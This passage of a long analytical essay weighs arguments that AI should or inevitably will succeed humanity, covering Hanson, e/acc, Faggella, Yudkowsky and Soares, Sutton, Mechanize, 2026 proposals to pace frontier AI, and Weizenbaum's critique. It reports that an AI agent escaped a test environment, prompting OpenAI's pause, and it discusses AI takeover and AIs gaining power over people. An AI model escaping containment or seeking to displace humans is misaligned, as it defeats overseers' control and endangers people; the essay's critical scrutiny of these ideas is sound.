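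Ordinary family trees support Hanson better than his broad definition of genes does. A person can have 1,024 ancestors ten generations back but inherits DNA from only about half of them, because parents pass it on in a limited number of long pieces. The rest are still ancestors, so a person can descend from someone even after everything that ancestor passed down has been lost. But then we learn very little about what AIs would be like from calling them descendants.

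Hanson's argument for tolerating strange values depends on history. A devout European of 1500 would probably have hated the thought of descendants who divorce freely and seldom go to church, yet few of those descendants think he should have had the power to prevent them. Hanson made a similar comparison in a comment that readers of the website LessWrong discussed under the title *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*. One replied that descendants have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. The man of 1500 was also long dead by the time his family stopped going to church, whereas people would have to live alongside the AIs whose values replaced theirs.

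The game designer Frank Lantz found Hanson's approach "extremely compelling". In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he described it as an attempt to treat fear of AI as one case of a more general fear of the future and of changing values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the same argument more critically in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. By his account, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, or to pursue goals that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies that AIs are more likely to do either, and attributes the extra fear to an instinctive dislike of outsiders. On this account, whether the extra fear is prejudice depends on what AIs are likely to do, since it would be reasonable to fear them more if they really were more likely to kill people.

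Hanson also compared restricting AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people living in space might one day attack it. He argued that until somebody lives in space, there are only two kinds of possible descendant, and no rival to oppose. But the settlers would be human beings with human feelings, and they or their parents would have chosen to go. The comparison fits a friendly, conscious AI much better than it fits the machines in the example.

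In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery compared AI succession to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thought this was quite unlike apes evolving into humans, even if the llamas made better use of the Earth. Hanson could reply that the chimpanzees taught the llamas nothing, whereas AIs learn from human writing. That would give the AIs a stronger claim to be heirs, but it would not answer her complaint about the sterilised chimpanzees. Panickssery would prefer humanity's biological line to continue even if it spread more slowly and produced less total good. She allowed that a worthy AI successor would be worth attempting if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

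Others would accept only successors that were once people. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, pointed out that many technologists want posthumans to replace the human species but reject wholly separate AIs, because they hope to become the posthumans themselves. These technologists would not count a separate AI as an heir even if it preserved and understood human culture.

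### The pull of free energy

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, judge the future by a physical standard. They want people to develop AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement in 2022 and wrote under the name Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. In England's account, matter that draws free energy from an outside source can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and release more of it as waste heat. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or fuel.

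The two men concluded that the universe favours whatever captures the most free energy. They described life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of capturing it, and wanted people to follow this "will of the universe". They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that consciousness and intelligence would have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

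By this standard the machines in the example score very highly. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the stars of the Milky Way give off very roughly 10³⁷. A civilisation that captured all of that starlight would score about 5 × 10²³ times as high as today's, whether it used the energy to study the libraries or to make paper clips.

The physics does not support as much as Verdon and bayeslord wanted. They cited a theorem that compares the probability of a microscopic change with that of the same change running backwards:

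P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the change releases into surroundings at temperature T, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is 20 times kT, the change is nearly 500 million times as likely as its reversal. But the formula does not imply that a change that releases more heat is more likely than a different change that releases less. A log can lie in a shed for years without catching fire, even though burning it would release so much heat that the ash and smoke would never turn back into a log. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes e/acc's version as a principle that favours "ever more complex, intelligent and productive life", which goes well beyond this formula.

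They also relied on a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher about how fast average fitness rises. In its simplest form, when offspring exactly resemble their parents, the theorem is:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Fitness, w, is the number of offspring or copies, w̄ is its average and Var(w) is its variance. Suppose half the programs in a population make one copy each and the other half make three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by Var(w)/w̄, or a half, to 2.5. Verdon and bayeslord took this as a reason to protect variety and competition. But the calculation gives the same result whether the successful programs cure diseases or send spam.

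*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* introduces value into its argument by changing a word. It first says that living things convert free energy into entropy, or disorder, and later that advanced civilisations convert it into "utility". A forest fire produces a lot of entropy, but nobody would call the result useful. Verdon and bayeslord needed a reason to think that what captures energy is also good, and they did not give one.

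A reader commented below their post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. In the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a contributor made the same point in philosophical terms, accusing the movement of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. According to the contributor, supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless because it will win, but even if that were true, the outcome could still be bad.

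Verdon and bayeslord told readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which feel nothing, because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. They also suggested that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, but in that case there would be no highly intelligent zombies to compete with. If zombies are possible, competition will favour feeling only if it does something useful for the machines that have it. An unconscious machine that registered damage and avoided it might do just as well as one that suffered, and might do better if feeling used extra energy.

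The example is therefore a problem for e/acc. Verdon would presumably say that the library-keepers would lose to conscious rivals. But if they won, they would count as a success by his energy standard.

### Faggella's worthy successor

In the abstract of his May 1994 talk, Moravec wrote that once robots could reason like humans, humanity would either "have produced a worthy successor" or have transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. He described there what the successor could do, but not what made it worthy. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing company, has since used "worthy successor" as the title of an essay, a series of podcast interviews and a symposium.

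Faggella defines a worthy successor as a being that surpasses the whole human race in ability, intelligence, capacity to survive "and (subsequently) moral value" (quoted in Sutner, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). He expects humanity to fade out fairly soon after machines reach general intelligence. He doubts people will have much control over this, but thinks they might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". He wants the machines to keep "the torch of life" alight across the galaxies.

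The word "subsequently" in his definition suggests that moral value follows from capability, but a very capable machine that felt nothing might have no moral value of its own. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel noted that most philosophers think no being matters more than a human, and asked whether some future being might. A trillion happy machines could have more total value than humanity even if none mattered more than one person. A single machine would need a moral standing far above any person's to outweigh eight billion people. Greater intelligence does not obviously confer that standing, since few people think clever humans matter more than others.

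Faggella put more emphasis on consciousness at the symposium, which he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel described the symposium in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). It was invitation-only, and Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers. The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

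Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral hopes for ever to "23 chromosomes" (human cells have 23 pairs) or ask "the cosmic questions". According to Samuel, Faggella described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and create kinds of bliss and value that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't they let it? The audience applauded loudly.

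Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed. He wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing and insisted that this was still possible. Faggella called him brave and joked that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which was a fair estimate of how unusual the gathering was. Samuel found that the guests' views varied, and some wanted to improve or merge with humans rather than replace them. Attendance therefore does not show that a guest, let alone the guest's employer, agreed with the organiser.

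Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the large AI companies told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. This is close to Moravec's cultural standard. Faggella instead requires the flame, which the machines in the example lack even though they have all the text. Moravec and Faggella might both have welcomed the same AI, but for different reasons.

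Faggella's standard is still vague about what else a successor needs. Shapiro, who once held similar views, reported in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that Faggella also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively took to mean the spark of life. Carlsmith gave a more cautious answer on Faggella's podcast, in the episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. He proposed that the successor might be a wiser civilisation, in which AI helps people to think more clearly, rather than a single entity that replaces them. This is nearer to Carson's position than to Faggella's.

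Applied to the machines that keep the libraries and feel nothing, the four standards give these results:

| Whose standard | What it looks for | Are the machines heirs? | Is their future good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Human culture carried on | Yes, if they use the libraries | Yes, if culture is what matters |
| Hanson | Descent from people, even with strange values | Yes | Descent alone does not settle it |
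| Verdon | Free energy captured | Biology and ancestry do not matter | Yes, while they keep growing |
| Faggella | Consciousness and new forms of value | Not worthy ones | No |

### Finding out whether a machine feels anything

Faggella's standard handles the example better than the others, but nobody knows how to apply it. No good instrument exists, and people disagree even about what one should detect, as Moravec's argument with Roger Penrose showed.

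Asking the machines whether they have feelings would not help much. They have every novel and diary ever written, so they could describe grief or the taste of oranges as well as any human. Today's language models can draw on human writing in the same way, on a smaller scale. The more completely a machine inherits human culture, the less its talk about feelings proves, so a machine that meets Moravec's standard is harder to check against Faggella's.

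In 2023 a group led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long tried looking inside AI systems instead. They listed 14 features that several scientific theories associate with consciousness, and checked which of them current systems had. One of these theories holds that a mind is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialised parts of itself at once. The list gives researchers something definite to examine, but the group had to assume that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. Penrose and John Searle reject that assumption, so a machine with all 14 features would not persuade them that it was conscious.

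A defender of succession might reply that people often act without certainty. Let H be the value of a future that people keep, and V the much larger value of a future full of happy machines. If p is the probability that the machines would be happy, q the probability that they would suffer just as intensely, and a future without feeling is worth nothing, the expected value of succession is:

(p − q) × V

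If V is a thousand times H, succession comes out ahead as soon as p exceeds q by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But without a way to tell what machines feel, nobody has good grounds for saying that p is larger than q at all. If they are equal, the answer is zero however large V is. The calculation also treats succession as a choice that people must make now, when they could instead wait until they understood consciousness better. If waiting proved a mistake, they would lose some time, but they could not undo their own extinction.

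### How much of human value must survive

Even a machine with feelings might do nothing worthwhile with them. In a 2009 essay, "Value Is Fragile", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that losing just one could leave the future almost worthless. In his best-known example, a mind shares every human value except a dislike of repetition. It might find the single best experience available and replay it until the end of the universe, with no reason to seek friendship, discovery or anything else new.

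Yudkowsky thought that more than one of these losses would be this serious, but not that all of them would. He also imagined a mind with every human value except concern for conscious experience. It would go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, almost exactly like the library-keepers. A historian can know everything about Aztec religion without wanting to sacrifice anyone, and the machines may likewise understand perfectly from their libraries what people valued without acting on it.

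This is a much stricter test of inheritance than Moravec's. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made a related argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to give AIs strange goals their makers did not intend, much as evolution gave people a taste for sucralose, a sweetener with no food value. They do not think such an AI would lead a joyful life after humans were gone.

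Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied that the argument would also apply to human descendants, who will change through selection and training, including the training that culture provides. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, and joy is very rare among possible minds, then distant human descendants should turn out joyless and murderous too. Hardly anyone believes this, so Hanson concluded that something must be wrong with the premises. He thought that joy was probably common, that a mind's training does give some indication of what it will want, and that people might be able to keep influencing AIs for a long time.

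One of the book's two authors, apparently Yudkowsky, replied below *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that good things survive when minds that love fun deliberately make other minds that love fun. He compared this to engineers improving a car engine by changing its design on purpose, whereas random changes to the blueprint would stop the engine working. Hanson asked whether such informed changes were any easier to make to human descendants than to AIs.

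Yudkowsky could answer that, for the next few centuries, inborn feelings will keep people's values within limits that need not hold for AIs, a point that also counts against Sutton. Hanson suspected that this was the real disagreement, and that Yudkowsky and Soares treated culture as minor compared with DNA. If most of what people value comes from culture, AIs that learn from human writing may inherit a good deal of it. But if most of it depends on how human brains grow, that writing would give AIs only a description of human values. Yudkowsky's answer is weaker over longer periods, because people may eventually redesign their own brains.

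Neither side needs to claim that no machine could be a good successor. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a mechanical mind could feel joy and marvel at the universe "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability". To rule out every successor, someone would have to show that no machine, however kind, happy and interesting, could have a future as good as humanity's. Appealing to present human values cannot show this, because people with those values are ready to admire minds better than their own and to be glad when others do well.

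An essay from the research organisation Forethought goes further and defends handing decisions to AIs that pursue what is good. It argues that a future run by humans would probably also fall far short of the best one possible, and that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so AIs need only do better than that. It suggests a bargain in which present human values govern the nearby region of space, while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as they can. This would let Carson keep his human civilisation and Faggella send his flame to other galaxies. But people would have to trust the AIs to keep the bargain long after the AIs had become too powerful for anyone on Earth to enforce it.

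Samuel objected to ranking humans against machines at all. She asked to whom a successor would be more valuable, writing that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". Her argument gives people a good reason to protect themselves even from a mind better than theirs by some cosmic measure. But conscious machines could say the same about themselves, so it gives people no reason to treat those machines' lives as worthless. The argument doesn't apply to the library-keepers, because nothing matters to them.

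## Whether succession is inevitable

Many people who welcome succession also think nobody can prevent it. If they are right, humanity can influence what kind of successor it gets but cannot choose to have none.

"Inevitable" can mean that succession will happen whatever anyone does, just as the Sun will eventually burn out. It can also mean that people could prevent succession if enough of them acted together, but won't because of rivalry and profit. Hans Moravec, Richard Sutton and the founders of the company Mechanize have each argued for inevitability. Their arguments mostly support the second claim, so past cases in which people had reason to hold back a technology are relevant.

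### Moravec's argument from competition

In his 1978 essay, Moravec asked why people should rush to build intelligent machines when any sane person might prefer to delay. He called his answer obvious but unpalatable:

1. Societies compete for resources and evolve as organisms do, so those that can keep expanding fastest eventually dominate.
2. Automation makes a society richer and better able to survive hard times.
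3. A country that halts technological development by itself will therefore fall to its rivals.
4. If the whole human race halted, a natural disaster would eventually kill it.

Moravec concluded that people would either keep developing machines that would outclass them or die out. If the United States alone stopped developing them, he expected it to succumb to the Soviet army or to the economic success of its trading partners. He thought the ideals behind the decision would then matter as little to the world as the opinions of a religious cult.

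The first premise exaggerates how harshly countries compete. Natural selection works because some organisms leave fewer descendants than others, but conquest has eliminated very few countries since 1945. Italy and Japan have grown slowly for decades and are still rich and independent. The Soviet Union did collapse, and its weakness in computing was one of its problems, so falling behind can be dangerous. But it had fallen behind in most of its economy, whereas a country could automate nearly everything and refuse only to build machines it could not control. Moravec, by contrast, assumed that a society either accepts or halts technological development as a whole.

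His third premise also fits badly with his own forecast, in which the machines outclass whoever builds them. Competition explains why a government would want powerful machines that obey it, but not why it would knowingly build its own replacement. A government might still do so by mistake, or because it feared its enemies more than its machines.

For the fourth premise, Moravec listed a deadly virus, an asteroid, an exploding sun, invaders from the stars and a black hole that swallows the galaxy. He reasoned that a growing civilisation could cope with bigger and bigger disasters, and that the bigger ones are rarer, so if it grew fast enough it would have some chance of surviving for ever. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the risks of extinction in successive centuries, the chance of surviving them all is:

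(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If the risk stays at 1% a century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. If growth instead halves the risk every century, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. Moravec's reasoning is therefore sound, provided growth reduces the risk quickly enough and brings no new risks.

But the risk of natural extinction is low enough to leave plenty of time. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated from humanity's 200,000-year survival that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. At that rate, a century's delay would carry a risk of about 0.1%. People can also reduce natural risks without superintelligence. In 2022, for example, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. So although Moravec's fourth premise is a good reason not to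 give up technology for ever, it gives little reason to hurry with superintelligence.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton's argument, which he gave in his 2025 interview with Patel, relies less on war and trade:

1. No government or organisation unites humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will go on to reach superintelligence.
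4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton thought all four steps were "clear and sure to happen", and Patel accepted them. But steps like these make a conclusion inevitable only if each one is nearly certain. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. To raise that to 99%, each step would need a chance of about 99.75%.

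The first step is true today, but rivals can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Only a few companies in a few countries can build the most advanced AI, so an agreement to slow it down might not need many members at first. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested in July 2026 that the United States and China would be enough to start.

The second step may not be necessary. Engineers already build capable AI systems that they understand poorly, so companies might reach superintelligence without working out how intelligence works. This helps Sutton's argument. The third step depends on what people choose to do, and in 2026 some of the people involved began to talk about stopping short of superintelligence.

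The fourth step describes a tendency rather than a law. Intelligence is the main reason humans have so much more power than chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans seldom rule. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it, because power also comes from laws, armies and property. Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would exceed a president's intelligence by much more than any physicist does, and that human institutions might not constrain it for long. That is plausible, but the outcome depends on how the machines behave and who controls them as well as on how intelligent they are.

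Gaining power also does not mean displacing everybody else. Suppose the world economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 1%. People would then have ten times as much as before. This would still be succession, because they would have lost the leading place, but it would be far from extinction. They would keep their 1% only if the machines respected their property or somebody could force them to, and Sutton's four steps do not show whether either condition would hold.

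Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it first appears. He predicted succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", which is more likely to come true than a prediction of either alone. A moment later he called the second group "AI-enabled, augmented humans", but he didn't say how much augmentation would count. A minister with a brain implant would presumably qualify, and perhaps so would one who relied heavily on an AI adviser. Sutton could therefore turn out to be right even if humans still governed, which is what opponents of succession want. To predict that machines themselves will take over, he would also need to show that augmented humans would lose to them. Moravec argued for this step by claiming that competition would force uploads to replace their human parts, but Sutton's argument doesn't include it.

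Sutton gave no date either. "Eventually" and "over time" would cover a succession that took 10,000 years, so someone could accept all four steps and still try to delay it for centuries.

### A future already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Sutton. They founded Mechanize to automate work, and they compare civilisation to a stream rushing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

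1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and people develop it soon after its preconditions are in place.
2. People can delay a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but they cannot forgo it.
3. Machines that replace workers have such an advantage over machines that only assist them.
4. The full automation of the economy is therefore inevitable.

This conclusion is about the automation of work, which doesn't by itself lead to succession. Moravec's pensioners live in an almost fully automated economy and are still the only voters. An argument from automation to succession needs a further premise, such as Sutton's fourth step.

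The evidence for the first premise is mostly cases of people making the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Whole civilisations have converged too: when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they also had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

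These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones, and if one AI company gave up, others would carry on. But Bell and Gray were both free to go ahead, so we can learn little from their case about what happens when every possible inventor has to obey the same rule.

It is also unclear what counts as a precondition. Potters in ancient Mexico made small animal figures with wheels, but nobody there built carts, probably because there were no horses or oxen to pull them. Barnett and colleagues could reply that draught animals were a missing precondition. But if a technology's preconditions include a use for it, they might also include permission to build it. The premise would then be true even if governments had banned superintelligence.

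The third premise is stronger. Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning. Someone with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any people. In most industries, employers who did not need workers would have lower costs than those who did. The exceptions are jobs in which customers want a human or the law requires one, such as serving on a jury.

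### When restraint has held

The second premise is the easiest to test against history. Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that people have held back. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it gave up little because it could burn coal and gas instead. Human cloning is harder for them to explain. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample but argue that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, because clones of gifted people would still have to grow up. This is a fair reply, since AI can bring benefits within months.

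They suggest nuclear weapons as a better test, since nothing else is as powerful, and observe that many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. "Many" is misleading, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after Hiroshima. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980. Treaties, inspections, alliances and threats have therefore restrained a technology that gives an overwhelming military advantage, even though the world was never united.

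But the great powers kept their own weapons. This suggests that the countries leading in AI might be more willing to stop others from catching up than to stop themselves. That may not be enough to prevent succession, because a single superintelligence could bring it about.

The clearest failure that Barnett and colleagues describe is the American attempt to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. In the 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials unscramble messages. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. The policy collapsed within about five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

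Restraint worked better for bombs than for encryption partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large and hard to hide, while encryption software is easy to copy. AI is like a bomb during training, which requires huge data centres full of chips that only a few firms can make. A trained model, like encryption software, is a file that anyone can copy. Governments therefore have a much better chance of preventing a dangerous model than of recalling one. This advantage may not last. If researchers halved the number of chips they needed every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years.

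Another difference is that the American government was trying to keep encryption from people who wanted it and had promised nothing in return. In an agreement between rivals, each side gains from the other's restraint, so the main danger is cheating. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, G what a country gains if it gets away with cheating and L what it loses if caught. Cheating pays on average only if:

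(1 − d) × G > d × L

If G and L are equal, inspectors need to catch only half of all cheats. If G is fifty times L, they must catch about 98% of them. An agreement about a decisive weapon is so hard to keep because G is large. But G is large only if the cheat can control what it builds. A government that expected a superintelligence to replace its makers would have nothing to gain from building one secretly, so an agreement to avoid superintelligence depends partly on how likely governments think they are to control it.

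### Proposals to limit AI in 2026

The most direct evidence about whether people will try to restrain AI comes from employees of the companies that build it, many of whom published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. The blogger thezvi reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By another count in the post, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

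The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to do so, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem similarly. The signatories' account of this pressure is very close to Moravec's third premise, but they treated it as a problem that governments could solve.

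In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that AI needed restraint but did not want the industry to regulate itself, especially as Amodei's company was winning the race. He wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Like Barnett and colleagues, he accepted that technology tends to go wherever there is money, but he pointed out that regulation changes where the money is.

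At the end of that month President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord on safety controls, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, writes that it was voluntary and created no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

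Two more detailed proposals followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helped to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

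Amodei thinks the danger of AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so he rejected the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Yet he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Moravec gave much the same reason in 1978, with the Soviet Union as the rival. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this would not limit what either country builds.

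Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and the gap between that and Anthropic's 14 gives some idea of how much competition limits what a company will do alone.

In 2017 Altman expected superhuman AI to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead presented the future as something to choose deliberately. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. If they mean it, this contradicts Sutton's third step. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as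 safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. OpenAI reported that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause materially weakened its competitive position. A company can therefore pause on its own for a while, but OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

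Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better.

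Companies could get around a limit on perplexity by using reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. By that measure AI overtook humans years ago, when it could do very little of the work people do. Nobody has found a unit of intelligence that inspectors could count the way arms-control inspectors count missiles.

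Amodei's plan also faced political opposition. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, though the waiting period would delay Anthropic's own models too. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

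The leaders of these companies were therefore willing to propose limits on themselves, at least if their rivals had to accept them too. That counts against any claim that nobody in the race wants to slow down. But by early December 2026 no binding agreement limited how capable AI could become, so Sutton's first step was still fairly accurate.

Most of the proposals would also delay succession rather than prevent it. If reaching superintelligence took ten more generations of models, Amodei's waiting period would add 600 to 900 days. Barnett and colleagues could call that another barrier in the stream. OpenAI's limits could in principle last forever, but only if companies and governments were willing to enforce them.

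### Whether it will happen and whether it should

Proving that succession will happen would not show that it should, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die sooner. In 2023 Sutton advised people not to resist succession, but this advice fits badly with the claim that it is inevitable. If resistance is bound to fail, it will not change the outcome, so the advice matters most if resistance might succeed. Hugo de Garis took that possibility seriously enough to expect a war over succession.

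Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring enormous wealth, cures that greatly extend lives, and an end to chronic pain. Since they think only the timing of automation is undecided, they want it to come soon, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

The case for developing AI quickly depends on what a delay would achieve. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of roughly 8 billion. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people alive. On average, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance that AI would kill everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, so their view that automation is inevitable does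 not answer someone who thinks a year of safety research would reduce the risk by that much.

People who welcome succession can favour delay for similar reasons. Dan Faggella, who wants a worthy successor to inherit the galaxy, supported the July letter. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he called it a step towards the middle ground between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI "into the world in all directions".

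Calling an outcome inevitable can also help bring it about. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. If every company reasons this way, each will build the technology because it expects the others to.

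## Why the idea appeals: its critics' explanations and the replies

People who believe that nobody can prevent succession have a reason to look for ways to live with it, such as thinking of the machines as children. Critics have long asked why this idea attracts the people who build the machines. Their answers include envy of mothers, the excitement of invention, religious hope and a guilty conscience.

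### Weizenbaum on envy and the body

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, was born to Jewish parents in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany for the United States in 1936. He later told a German audience that Hans Moravec's future amounted to genocide. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview first published in German in 2000, Pörksen mentioned that Moravec called robots his children. Weizenbaum replied that it was no coincidence that a man was talking this way. He thought the men who dominated AI envied women's ability to bear children, which he called "uterine envy", and that they could now pretend to produce children too, ones more intelligent than any human being.

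The fact that men did most of the talking is weak evidence for this explanation, because men also did most of the research. If nine in ten people in a field are men, ten people chosen at random from it will all be men about 35% of the time. Testing the explanation would require comparing men and women who do the same work.

In a January 1999 Wired News article, Moravec denied that his idea had anything to do with his having no biological children. His denial isn't conclusive, because people often misjudge their own motives. But Marvin Minsky had three children, and Elon Musk has more than a dozen. Weizenbaum could answer that a father still cannot give birth, but then his explanation would apply to every man, including the many in AI who dislike the idea.

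Weizenbaum also thought that Moravec despised the body. He pointed out that Minsky had called the brain a "meat machine" rather than using the word "flesh", and that people can do whatever they like with meat. Moravec did find the body frustrating. He told Platt that it "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist", and that people live just long enough to start working things out before their brains deteriorate. This sounds more like impatience than contempt, and many people who don't want to become machines feel the same.

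Weizenbaum's remarks about pride are more convincing. The philosopher Günther Anders had used the term "Promethean shame" for the inferiority people feel beside the machines they have made. Weizenbaum agreed, but said that almost every programmer also feels pride, because the superior program is his own work. A father whose daughter beats him at chess feels much the same mixture, which may be one reason the comparison with children comes so easily.

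He worried mainly about what such language does to people. He saw little point in arguing over whether Moravec's robots were feasible, but he thought the picture of humans as replaceable information processors was already spreading. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, which made it easier to murder them, and he thought calling people machines also destroyed reverence for them and made their possible end seem bearable. He had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and according to Platt, he considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

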